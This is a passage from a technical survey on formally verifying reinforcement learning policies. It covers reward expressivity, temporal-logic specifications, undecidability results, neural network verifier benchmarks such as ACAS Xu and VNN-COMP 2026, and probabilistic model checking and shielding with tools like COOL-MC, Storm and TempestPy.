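Their algorithm determines in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists for any finite environment with known transitions, and constructs one if it does. Knowing the environment matters, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which a reward can express tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

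None of this prevents verification, because a verifier can state the requirement directly. The usual language is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which adds operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. For the delivery robot, "never collide, and eventually reach the door" becomes

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{collision} \;\wedge\; \mathsf{F}\,\text{door}$$

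Translating such a formula back into a reward to train an agent causes difficulties. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 on arrival and the discount factor is 0.99. A slow route that always arrives after 100 steps is worth $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. A short cut that arrives after one step half of the time, and otherwise leaves the robot stranded, is worth about 0.50. The agent takes the short cut, although the slow route is certain to satisfy "eventually reach the door". A discount factor closer to 1 would correct this case, but the problem would return with a still slower route.

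*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that, in some environments, no single discounted reward guarantees for all transition probabilities that the policy with the highest reward is also the one most likely to reach the goal. Giving the reward function a memory of the whole run does not help. Rewards averaged over an endless run do work for reaching a goal and for staying safe, but they are much more sensitive to small errors in the model than discounted rewards.

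### Why samples cannot settle questions about an unlimited future

Writing the requirement in temporal logic does not help an agent that must learn the transition probabilities by trial and error. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, explain why with an example that amounts to a choice between two buttons. Each press has no effect with probability $1-p$. With probability $p$, one button takes the agent to its goal, and the other takes it to a trap it cannot escape. The agent must eventually reach the goal but does not know which button is which.

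If it knew, it could press the right button until it worked and would succeed with certainty. But it learns nothing until a press has an effect, and the chance of seeing any effect in $N$ presses is at most $1-(1-p)^N$. If it sees none, it can only guess. To choose correctly with probability at least $1-\delta$, it therefore needs

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

Reaching 95 per cent reliability takes about 2,300 presses if $p$ is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since the agent does not know $p$, no number of presses chosen in advance is guaranteed to be enough.

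A deadline removes the problem. If the agent has to reach the goal within 100 steps and $p$ is one in a million, even the right button succeeds only about once in 10,000 attempts, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the chance of success. Without a deadline, an event with any positive probability per step will eventually happen, so the choice of button decides the outcome however small $p$ is.

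Yang and colleagues proved that this holds for LTL in general. Unless a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run satisfies the formula, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability from a number of samples that does not depend on the unknown probabilities. "Reach the door within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the door" and "never collide" do not. When Yang and colleagues ran several existing learning algorithms on the example with two buttons, the number of samples needed for reliable success rose steeply as $p$ fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

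At about the same time, Alur and colleagues independently proved that no algorithm can give such a guarantee for safety specifications, because the best policy can depend on an arbitrarily small probability. Suppose the delivery robot is at the blind corner and its only requirement is never to collide. If waiting is perfectly safe, the best policy is to wait forever. If each wait carries a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, a robot that waits forever is certain to be hit, so the best policy is to drive on at once and accept the 5 per cent risk. In a formal example by Alur and colleagues, two models differ by an equally small amount, yet the best policy for one is certain to fail in the other. Discounted rewards avoid this sensitivity because they give little weight to the distant future, which is also why they cannot express "eventually".

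These theorems are about learning a good policy, but the example also shows a limit on what samples can reveal about a given policy. After a million waits without a collision, we can be 95 per cent confident that the risk per wait is below about three in a million. The total risk over the next 1,000 waits is then at most 0.3 per cent. Over unlimited waiting, the total risk could be zero or 100 per cent, and a finite number of observations cannot rule out either.

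Yang and colleagues describe several ways around the result. Designers can set a deadline, or use a variant of LTL that gives less weight to distant events. An algorithm can also report a bound on how far its policy is from optimal, although the bound may be too loose to be useful. A guarantee is also possible if someone knows the smallest transition probability in the environment. A simulator's developer may be able to look it up, but in a real corridor it is likely to be among the hardest things to measure.

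### Agents that cannot see the whole state

So far the agent has known which state it is in, but the delivery robot cannot see whether somebody is standing behind the blind corner. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models this situation. The agent receives observations that depend on the state, and from them it can calculate a belief, a probability for each possible state. Even with two states there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so a planner cannot list them all.

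Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that some central questions about an agent are undecidable when it has only probabilistic information about the state and no fixed limit on the number of steps. For example, no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether there is a plan that succeeds with more than a given probability.

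The difficulty is clearest for an agent that receives no useful observations, so its plan is just a list of actions. A computer can go through all such lists in order of length and calculate each one's probability of success. This search will find a good enough plan if one exists, but otherwise it runs forever, and no general rule can determine when to stop. If the plan's length is limited, the search always ends, though it may take a very long time.

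The result also covers discounted rewards, but it matters less there in practice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, everything after the first 1,000 steps adds less than 0.005 to the total. A planner can therefore ignore the later steps and calculate the best achievable value to within 0.005, but it cannot always determine whether that value lies just above or just below a given threshold.

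Questions that do not depend on exact probabilities can be easier. According to *Quantum partially observable Markov decision processes* (2014), whether some policy can reach a goal state is decidable for ordinary POMDPs but not for quantum ones. For an ordinary POMDP, an algorithm only has to track which states are possible, and a finite model has finitely many sets of possible states.

Undecidability is also a weaker argument against verification than it may seem, because these theorems are about whether a good policy *exists*, while a verifier usually checks a particular policy. If that policy chooses its action from the current observation or a finite memory, combining it with a finite POMDP gives a finite Markov chain, and the policy's probability of failure is computable. This argument applies less directly to recurrent neural networks, whose memory consists of real numbers.

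### Impossible or only expensive

If the MDP is known and finite and the policy is fixed, the probability of ever reaching a collision can be found even with an unlimited horizon, by solving a set of linear equations, one for each state. For the delivery robot at the corner, the equation is $x = 0.2x + 0.04$, which gives the same 0.05 as before. The solving time grows only polynomially with the number of states, but that number can be enormous. Landers and Doryab put it at about $10^{170}$ for the board game Go.

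| Question | Can an algorithm always answer it? | What would make it easier |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is this policy ever to collide, in a known finite MDP? | yes, but the number of states may be too large | a smaller model |
| Can this network cause a collision within $t$ steps of a known environment? | yes for ReLU networks and simple dynamics, but unrolling may take exponential time | an inductive proof |
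| How likely is this policy ever to collide, judging only from sampled runs? | no | a deadline, or a known minimum probability |
| Does any policy succeed with more than a given probability, if the agent cannot see the state? | no, if the horizon is unlimited | a deadline |

Both impossible questions combine an unlimited horizon with missing information, either about the transition probabilities or about the current state. Since no robot operates forever, designers can always set a time limit, but the resulting question may still be very hard to answer. Suppose a robot will operate for ten years, and its owner wants 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a collision in that time is below 1 per cent. With no model, the owner would have to observe about 3,000 years of operation without a collision.

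## Solver experiments on single decisions of a policy

An owner who has a robot's policy network can prove some properties of its single decisions without a model of the environment or 3,000 years of observation. A solver can often check such a property in seconds.

As in the earlier example of an obstacle straight ahead, the owner has to choose a set $\mathcal{X}$ of inputs to check and a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of forbidden outputs.

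Some solvers search for an input $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$ with $f(x)$ in $\mathcal{Y}$. If the search succeeds, the owner has a counterexample. If the solver can rule out every input, the policy passes. Other solvers calculate an over-approximation $\hat{R}$ of the outputs that the network can produce from $\mathcal{X}$. The policy passes if this set misses $\mathcal{Y}$ altogether:

$$\hat{R} \cap \mathcal{Y} = \varnothing \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \notin \mathcal{Y} \ \text{ for all } x \in \mathcal{X}$$

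If $\hat{R}$ lies partly inside $\mathcal{Y}$, the check is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only outputs that never occur. For this second kind of solver, the survey by Marzari and colleagues defines a violation as $\hat{R}$ lying entirely inside $\mathcal{Y}$. This can happen only if every input in $\mathcal{X}$ breaks the rule, although one such input is enough to make the policy unsafe.

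### A check on a network with two nodes

Suppose a policy has one input $x$, a scaled sensor reading, and chooses between "turn" and "forward". Its network has two ReLU nodes, $h_1$ and $h_2$:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x+1), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, x), \quad \text{turn} = h_1 + 0.5, \quad \text{forward} = h_2$$

When an obstacle is ahead, noise can put $x$ anywhere between −1 and 1, and the robot must turn. Interval propagation computes the lowest and highest possible values layer by layer. Here $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1, which gives the score ranges in the top row of the table. These ranges overlap, so the check is inconclusive, even though the lowest score for "turn" and the highest score for "forward" never occur for the same input.

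Branch and bound deals with the problem by cutting the region into parts and bounding each part separately. One cut at zero is enough here:

| Readings | Score for "turn" | Score for "forward" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0 to 1 | inconclusive |
| −1 to 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 | always turns |
| 0 to 1 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0 to 1 | always turns |

A search-based solver reaches the same result by algebra, treating the two cases of each ReLU separately. For these readings $x+1$ is never negative, so only $h_2$ needs to be split into cases. "Forward" could win or tie only if $0 \ge x + 1.5$ for some negative $x$, or if $x \ge x + 1.5$ for some non-negative $x$. Neither is possible between −1 and 1, so the rule holds for all the infinitely many readings in that range.

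Practical verifiers combine these ideas. They replace constant bounds with linear functions of the input, which preserve some of the dependencies, and they split either the input region or the cases of individual nodes.

### How ACAS Xu became a benchmark

The policy that researchers have checked most often in this way is that of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process (MDP) and used dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible outcomes, to calculate a score for each action in each state. The resulting table took up about two gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers, so in 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the scores in a small fraction of the space. Although the policy comes from an MDP, the networks learned it from the table by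 supervised learning, and no agent learned it by trial and error.

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a rounded value of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each takes five inputs, which describe the other aircraft's position and heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

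In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used these networks to test Reluplex, a search-based solver, on ten properties. One property requires that "clear of conflict" not get the best score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Later researchers reused the networks and properties to compare their own solvers.

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the latest round of a yearly contest between them. Its ACAS Xu benchmark applies four properties to all 45 networks and six more to one network each, which makes 186 instances. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds, and three tools solved all 186 instances. They proved the property in 139 and found a counterexample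 in 47. One of the three, PyRAT, took between one and three seconds for each of the first 42 instances.

In flight, an advisory changes the positions of the aircraft and determines which of the 45 networks gives the next advisory. The 186 instances include neither effect. Each consists of one network, a range for each input and a condition on the scores, as it would for a classifier. The test does not use the transition structure from which the designers derived the policy.

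### Control policies in the verifier competition

The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances. Judging by their descriptions, or by their names where the report gives no description, seven benchmarks (23 per cent) concern controllers, with 488 instances (13 per cent). Three of the seven are variants of ACAS Xu, with 286 instances. The others concern an aircraft taxiing by camera, adaptive cruise control, and the stability or safety of several simpler systems.

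Two other benchmarks are partly about control. One includes networks that choose the bitrate for streaming video, and the other contains harder versions of old problems, some from ACAS Xu. Counting both in full would raise control's share to 30 per cent of benchmarks and 22 per cent of instances. A single benchmark on classifying sentences has 1,080 instances, more than all of these together.

Verifier developers do check policies, but mostly one decision at a time. In at least two benchmarks, with 92 instances, the network under test also contains a model of how the system moves. Checking one step can then support a conclusion about whole runs, as in the inductive proofs described earlier.

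These instances can be difficult even when the networks are tiny. One of the two benchmarks concerns a quadrotor, and Ladner and colleagues list its network as having 275 parameters. PyRAT, which came third overall, solved only 8 of the 80 quadrotor instances, but 15 of 18 instances for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The comparison is rough, since the two sets differ in much besides network size, and the two leading tools solved all 80 quadrotor instances. Still, it is consistent with the argument that covering a large set of states can be harder than covering a small region around one input.

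The competition also offers some evidence that researchers inherited tools built for single decisions. Until 2026, its standard specification language could not express a property that applies the same network more than once, as running a policy does. Anyone submitting a problem with several steps had to build the steps into one larger network. A new version removes this restriction, and every benchmark in the main track has already been translated into it.

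Building a solver has also become much easier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak wrote Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it ranked second among 13 tools. If a shortage of tools has held back multi-step verification, it may not for much longer.

A solver based on a sound algorithm can still have bugs. In the main track, the organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 58 from nnenum. Many solvers also model the network with exact real numbers, while the deployed network uses rounded ones, so the solver's result can differ from the network's when two scores are almost equal. An engineer who relies on a proof for a real aircraft would want to confirm it with a second tool.

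### Measuring how much of the input region breaks a rule

A counterexample proves that a policy breaks a rule somewhere, but doesn't show how widely. Mazouni and colleagues describe a method by Corsi and colleagues (2021) that measures this. It starts from behavioural properties, which compare the scores of different actions instead of limiting one output. Their tool, ProVe, repeatedly divides the input region until the score ranges within each part no longer overlap. It then adds up the parts in which the policy chooses the wrong action to get the violation rate, the percentage of the input region where the policy breaks the rule.

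If training had set the constant in the two-node network's score for "turn" to −0.25 instead of 0.5, the network would select "forward" whenever $x$ is below −0.75. This covers one eighth of the region between −1 and 1, so the violation rate would be 12.5 per cent.

The robot may make the mistake more or less often than in one encounter out of eight, because the violation rate weights every reading equally, while the policy's own actions affect which readings occur. If the robot's turns keep bringing $x$ close to −1, it will make the mistake much more often. It will never make it if $x$ never falls below −0.75.

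Enumeration goes further and lists the regions where a policy fails. Producing an exact list is at least as hard as solving any problem in #P, a class of counting problems such as finding how many solutions a formula has. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes RF-ProVe, a method that accepts a small error. RF-ProVe runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and uses the results to train decision trees, which divide the input space into boxes. It keeps the boxes in which every sampled input has the property of interest, and tests them again with new samples.

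The size of the second sample follows from a short calculation. To be 99.9 per cent confident that at least 99.5 per cent of a box has the property, one needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.001}{\ln 0.995} \approx 1{,}379$$

random inputs, all of which must have it. If the true share were lower than 99.5 per cent, the chance of 1,379 successes in a row would be below 0.1 per cent. The second test makes a considerable difference. On the hardest task, 3.4 per cent of the volume of the boxes was wrong without it and 0.3 per cent with it.

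However, the stated confidence applies to one box at a time, and a method that tests a thousand boxes has many chances to accept a bad one. Fixing this would take little computation, since testing about 2,760 inputs per box would give 99.9 per cent confidence in all thousand boxes together.

The experiments compared RF-ProVe with exact enumeration and two other approximate methods, PREMAP and ε-ProVe. *PREMAP* (2024) builds regions that provably contain only inputs with the property. ε-ProVe, from *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023), combines sampling with branch and bound. VCAS is another set of networks that advise aircraft, and its results are averages over the set. Dubin's rejoin is a reinforcement learning task in which an aircraft must rejoin a formation. Coverage is the share of the true region that a method found, and error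 is the share of the method's answer that lies outside that region.

| Task | Method | Regions listed | Coverage | Error | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
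| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

On VCAS, exact enumeration took 1 hour 45 minutes, while RF-ProVe found 90 per cent of the region in less than a second. On Dubin's rejoin, the exact method could not process the network, and only RF-ProVe reached the target of 90 per cent coverage. ε-ProVe ran into memory problems after listing nearly 5,000 regions, which would be too many for an engineer to interpret.

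Whether 90 per cent coverage is enough depends on the purpose. An engineer listing inputs on which the policy is safe can tolerate gaps, because leaving out some safe inputs is merely cautious. In that case an error of zero, as with PREMAP, matters more than coverage. For a list of dangerous inputs, coverage matters more, because the missing 10 per cent are dangers that nobody has located.

The survey by Marzari and colleagues reprints these results and describes them as coverage of *unsafe* inputs. But the property in the VCAS experiment is only that the first of nine advisories has the highest score, which is not in itself unsafe. The figures show how quickly each method can map a region of decisions, but they don't measure how often these policies choose badly.

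### A robot that passes every check and never arrives

Suppose a robot stands in front of a wide obstacle, with its goal directly behind the obstacle. The policy turns the robot 10 degrees at a time towards the side on which the goal lies. When the robot points 5 degrees to the right of the goal, it turns left, which leaves it pointing 5 degrees to the left. It then turns right, back to its original heading. A solver that checks all readings within sensor noise of these two headings will prove that the policy never selects "forward" in either. The policy passes this check even though the robot alternates between left and right turns forever.

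The policy violates the liveness property "eventually reach the goal". It never hits anything, so a multi-step check for collisions would not expose this fault either.

A stricter rule for single decisions does not really help, because neither turn is wrong in itself. A policy that turned the same way in both positions, whether left or right, would take the robot round the obstacle. To reject the alternating policy, the rule must forbid either its left turn or its right turn, which also rejects the policy that always turns that way. An engineer could accept this and require robots to pass every obstacle on the left, but would have to foresee the problem first.

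A verifier can catch the fault directly only if it is given the fact that a left turn in one position leads to the other. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) provides a language for such specifications. In one of its examples, each number in the state can rise by at most 0.5 after a positive action and fall by at most 0.5 after any other, which is already a small model of the environment. Even with a suitable language, liveness is easy to specify wrongly. The paper's sample liveness property also requires the last state in a sequence to differ from all the earlier ones. Taken literally, that would exclude the alternating robot from any check of three or more steps, since it keeps returning to the same two states.

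### Why step-wise checks are still worth running

A step-wise check needs no model of the environment, so its result still holds if the environment changes, as long as $\mathcal{X}$ still covers the readings the robot receives. For example, a proof that the robot turns away from any obstacle within a metre also holds in a new building.

Step-wise checks also scale better than any other kind of proof about policies. In tests reported in a survey by Marzari and colleagues, solvers that bound the outputs began to outperform exact ones as the number of properties grew. This matters because one policy may need thousands of checks, each for a different situation.

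The checks find counterexamples in a quarter of the ACAS Xu instances, even though the networks imitate a table that specialists had carefully optimised. Engineers can also use the results during training. Yang, Zheng and Chen repeatedly pause training to find the strictest version of a rule that the policy already satisfies. If the rule requires an output above 0, for example, they might at first be able to prove only that it stays above −5, and later above −2. They then adjust the rewards according to the remaining gap. On six standard control tasks, the resulting policies satisfied their rules and earned higher rewards than policies from an earlier method that also used a verifier during training.

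Some faults that solvers find may never matter, because a counterexample can be a combination of readings that no real run produces. An engineer can start a simulation from the counterexample state to see what follows, but this does not show whether the policy would ever reach that state on its own.

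## Exact model checking of a policy in a known environment

When the environment is known and finite, a model checking program can list every state that a policy can reach and calculate the probability of each outcome. An engineer who has used a solver to find a bad decision can then check whether the policy ever reaches a state where it makes that decision.

### Formulas with a probability attached

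Engineers usually write the specification in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which puts a probability limit on a temporal formula. For a robot, they might write

$$\mathsf{P}_{\le 0.03}(\mathsf{F}\,\text{crash}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathsf{P}_{\ge 0.97}(\neg\text{crash}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{goal})$$

The crash formula means that the robot eventually crashes with probability at most 3 per cent. The other formula, in which U stands for "until", requires that, with probability at least 97 per cent, the robot reaches the goal without crashing on the way. A robot that never moves satisfies the crash formula but violates the until formula, which combines a safety requirement with a liveness requirement. If every run is certain to end in either the goal or a crash, the two formulas are equivalent.

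A PCTL formula is either true or false, but model checkers can also compute the probability itself. This is more useful because one calculation then shows whether the formula holds for every possible probability threshold. If no policy is fixed, model checkers can compute the lowest or highest probability that any policy could achieve, which gives a standard for judging a trained policy.

### Building the induced chain state by state

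Storm is an open-source model checker for MDPs and related models. COOL-MC, which Dennis Gross and colleagues released in 2022, connects it to trained policies. As Gross (2026) explains in *COOL-MC*, the tool builds the induced Markov chain as follows:

1. Start at the initial state.
2. Run the policy on this state to get an action.
3. Look up the possible next states for that action in the model, and add them to the chain with their probabilities. Ignore all other actions.
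4. Do the same for each new state, but skip states that are already in the chain and states where the answer is already settled, such as a crash.
5. When no new states remain, pass the chain to Storm, which calculates the probability.

COOL-MC runs the neural network once for each reachable state, and Storm never processes the network itself. The method therefore works for any type of network, and a large one adds little difficulty. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) covers policies that choose at random between several actions. For these policies, the chain has to include the outcomes of every action the policy might choose.

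When a policy selects an unavailable action, such as a repair that costs more than the remaining budget, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. The result therefore applies to the policy together with this rule, and a robot that handles unavailable actions differently might behave worse.

### A robot that can go fast or slow

Suppose a robot has to cross a wet floor and can go fast or slow:

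| Action at the start | Reaches the goal | Stays at the start | Slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

After a slip, the robot recovers and returns to the start with probability 0.8, or crashes with probability 0.2. The policy always goes fast, so COOL-MC never uses the row for "slow". It begins at the start, gets the action "fast" from the policy, and adds the goal and the slipped state to the chain. From the slipped state it adds only the crash, because the start is already in the chain.

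Storm then has to solve one equation for each state whose outcome is still open. If $x$ is the probability of an eventual crash,

$$x_{\text{start}} = 0.1\,x_{\text{slipped}}, \qquad x_{\text{slipped}} = 0.8\,x_{\text{start}} + 0.2$$

Substituting one equation into the other gives $x_{\text{start}} = 0.02/0.92$, or about 2.2 per cent, so the policy satisfies a limit of 3 per cent. If the robot always goes slowly, the same method gives $0.002/0.502$, or about 0.4 per cent. However, the slow robot takes longer, needing an average of 2.0 moves to finish compared with 1.2 for the fast one, counting recoveries as moves.

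For any induced chain, the equations are

$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s,s')\,x_{s'}$$

with $x_s = 1$ for a crash and $x_s = 0$ for every state from which no crash is possible. A model checker has to identify these zero states before it solves anything. For a robot that waits at the start forever, the equation would otherwise be $x_{\text{start}} = x_{\text{start}}$, which is true of any number.

When a model has thousands of states, Storm usually solves the equations by successive approximation and stops when the answer hardly changes. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how the precision setting affects the result, using a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. Storm reports that the players' best chance of winning is 63 per cent at the default precision of one in a million, but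 58 per cent at a precision of 0.1. The method is "exact" in that it covers every run of the model without sampling, although the answer still has a numerical error, which the user can make very small.

### Requirements that depend on the past

Suppose the robot's owner wants it to reach the goal with at most one slip. In LTL, this is

$$\mathsf{F}\,\text{goal} \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}(\text{slip} \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{slip})$$

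The second part means that after any slip, the robot never slips again. The model's states cannot express this, because the robot's state at the start is the same whether or not it has slipped before.

Model checkers solve this problem with an automaton, a machine that reads the run step by step and records only what matters for the formula. Here it has three states: no slips, one slip, and more than one. The checker combines the chain and the automaton into a product, whose states are pairs such as "at the start, one slip". Ten of the 12 possible pairs can occur, because the robot cannot be in the slipped or crashed state without having slipped. The owner's requirement is now to reach the goal before the automaton counts a second slip, and the checker can calculate the probability of this with linear equations as before. The fast robot succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.972,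 and the slow one with probability 0.996.

The policy does not need to see the automaton's count for this check. It would need the count to behave differently after the first slip, just as the robot at the two junctions needed a record of its first turn. The product is therefore useful in training too, but the agent must then receive the larger state as its input.

Some formulas concern endless runs, such as "return to the charger again and again". The automaton for such a formula marks certain states, and a run satisfies the formula if it visits marked states infinitely often. A finite Markov chain is certain to enter a set of states that it never leaves, and it then visits every state in that set again and again. The checker finds all such sets and calculates the probability of entering one that contains a marked state. In the worst case, the size of the automaton grows doubly exponentially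 with the length of the formula, but specifications for robots are often short.

### Experiments on bridges and a taxi

In March 2026, Gross used COOL-MC to check a policy for maintaining three bridges over 20 years. Each year, the policy chooses whether to do nothing to each bridge, give it minor or major maintenance, or replace it. A bridge's condition ranges from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent), and the bridges share a budget that refills every four years. A reinforcement learning agent learned the policy using a network with four hidden layers of 512 nodes each.

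| Event within 20 years | Probability | States in the chain | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 3.55% | 27,856 | 51.1 |
| A bridge's condition becomes critical | 11.9% | 13,766 | 20.1 |
| A bridge's condition becomes poor | 36.2% | 5,174 | 6.5 |
| The budget runs out | 0.0001% | 27,033 | 56.6 |

The chain for "poor" is the smallest because COOL-MC stops exploring a run once the event has happened. The full MDP has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions. The chain for bridge failure has 18 per cent of those states but less than 0.5 per cent of the transitions, since it leaves out the actions the policy doesn't choose.

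Storm also calculated the lowest probability that any policy could achieve, which is zero for all four events, and Gross concludes that the learned policy is suboptimal. But the reward may explain some of the gap, because it also favoured spending less. The figure of 3.55 per cent does not describe real bridges, since Gross constructed the transition probabilities artificially.

Checks this fast allow engineers to experiment on a policy. In one experiment, Gross altered the policy's input so that the year always appeared to be one of the last four. The failure probability rose from 3.55 to 7.5 per cent. This suggests that the agent had learned to neglect maintenance towards the end of the plan, when a later collapse would no longer cost it any reward. (Not every experiment was so fast. Four checks with a different altered input took between 30 and 42 minutes each, although the chains were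 no larger, so the number of states does not determine the time by itself.)

Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, checked policies that had not learned from rewards at all. Two language models wrote the weights of small neural networks directly, as lists of numbers. In one environment, a taxi on a grid of five by five squares has to complete two jobs, and a full tank lasts for ten moves. The taxi must never carry a passenger with fewer than four units of fuel before both jobs are done:

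$$\mathsf{P}_{\ge 1}\big(\neg(\text{passenger} \wedge \text{fuel} < 4)\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{jobs done} = 2\big)$$

The model for this requirement has 6,880 states. Storm computed the optimal actions in every state where the outcome was not yet decided, which produced labelled examples like those used for classifiers. Gross could then measure each network's accuracy, the share of these states in which it chose an optimal action.

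In one run, the language model's original network had an accuracy of 37.9 per cent but satisfied the requirement with probability 1. After the language model received a list of the network's mistakes and edited the weights, accuracy rose to 98.4 per cent, but the probability of satisfying the requirement fell to 0. The language model then received this result from Storm and restored the probability to 1 with one more repair.

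Accuracy counts all states equally, including those the taxi never reaches. The original network made many mistakes, but all were in states that did not affect its route. The edited network chose wrongly in at most about 110 states, but its route led through at least one where the mistake was fatal. The bounds from imitation learning do not help here, because they require a low error rate on the states the expert or the learner visits, not just a low error rate over all states.

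This happened in one of six runs with the fuel requirement, so the experiment shows that a network can be highly accurate and still incorrect, but not how often this occurs. Conversely, when the task was only to complete two jobs, two networks with an accuracy of 39 per cent still succeeded with probability 1.

Gross also tested six networks written for two jobs on a task with three. All six had completed two jobs with probability 1. Four also completed three with probability 1, but the other two always failed. The original check could not have revealed these failures because it stopped at the end of the second job.

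The taxi experiment is also relevant to the earlier suggestion that researchers neglected agents because agents have no labels. A model checker can supply labels if a model of the environment exists. In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) used such labels to adapt a method for analysing classifiers that measures how strongly the activity of different nodes is correlated across a labelled dataset. They used the model checker to collect the states that a policy reaches, and labelled them according to the safety property or other criteria.

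### Blocking risky actions with a shield

A model checker can also produce a shield, a program that can prevent failures while a policy runs by blocking actions whose calculated risk is above a limit. The shield does not depend on how the policy works, so it can protect an agent that is still learning. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, which calculates shields from a model and adds them to ordinary training programs in Python.

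The risk of an action is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes this action now and then behaves as safely as possible:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\; x^{\min}_{s'}$$

Here $x^{\min}_{s'}$ is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from $s'$. Going slowly is safest for the robot on the wet floor, but even then, if it has just slipped, it crashes with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.004 = 0.203. The risk of going fast is therefore 0.1 × 0.203, or 2.0 per cent, and that of going slowly is 0.4 per cent. A shield with a limit of 1 per cent blocks "fast" and allows "slow".

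TempestPy can apply a shield before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions, so the learning algorithm must be able to handle such lists. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces any action that is too risky. This works with every algorithm but can distort learning, because the agent sees the results of actions it did not choose. If all available actions exceed the risk limit, a pre-shield permits only the least risky ones.

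The limit applies to each action separately, so the risk of a whole run can exceed it. With a limit of 2.1 per cent, the shield would allow the robot to go fast, on the assumption that it goes slowly afterwards. But a robot that goes fast every time has a crash probability of 2.17 per cent. The excess is small here but can be large. Suppose an agent can either stop safely or take a gamble that ends in disaster with probability 1 per cent and otherwise changes nothing. A shield with a limit of 1 per cent permits the gamble every time, so an agent that keeps gambling is certain to end in disaster eventually.

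A limit of zero avoids the problem, because a risk-free action can lead only to states where another risk-free action is available. For any other limit, an engineer can treat the policy and the shield as a single policy and model check the chain it induces.

Pranger and Könighofer compared training with and without shields on two small grids, averaging five training runs in each case. On one grid, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. With risk limits of 1 and 0.1 per cent, shielded agents seldom fell in and soon earned high rewards. The unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. On the other grid, the agent had to avoid an opponent, and the shield allowed no risk even if the opponent behaved as badly as possible for the agent. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one kept getting caught.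 Shields can thus improve learning as well as safety, at least when an accurate model is available.

### Adapting the method to large state spaces

Each variable added to the model multiplies the number of states, a problem known as state explosion. A fourth bridge would multiply the combinations of conditions by ten and the combinations of actions by four. The induced chain avoids the growth in actions but not all the growth in states, because each bridge deteriorates at random whatever the policy does.

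This limits the problems for which COOL-MC is most useful. If the full MDP is small enough, Storm can calculate an optimal policy directly, so a learned one is unnecessary. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) acknowledges that its model of intensive care is small enough for direct model checking, and argues that the tool's main advantage appears in larger environments. In those environments, the learned policy must reach few enough states to list.

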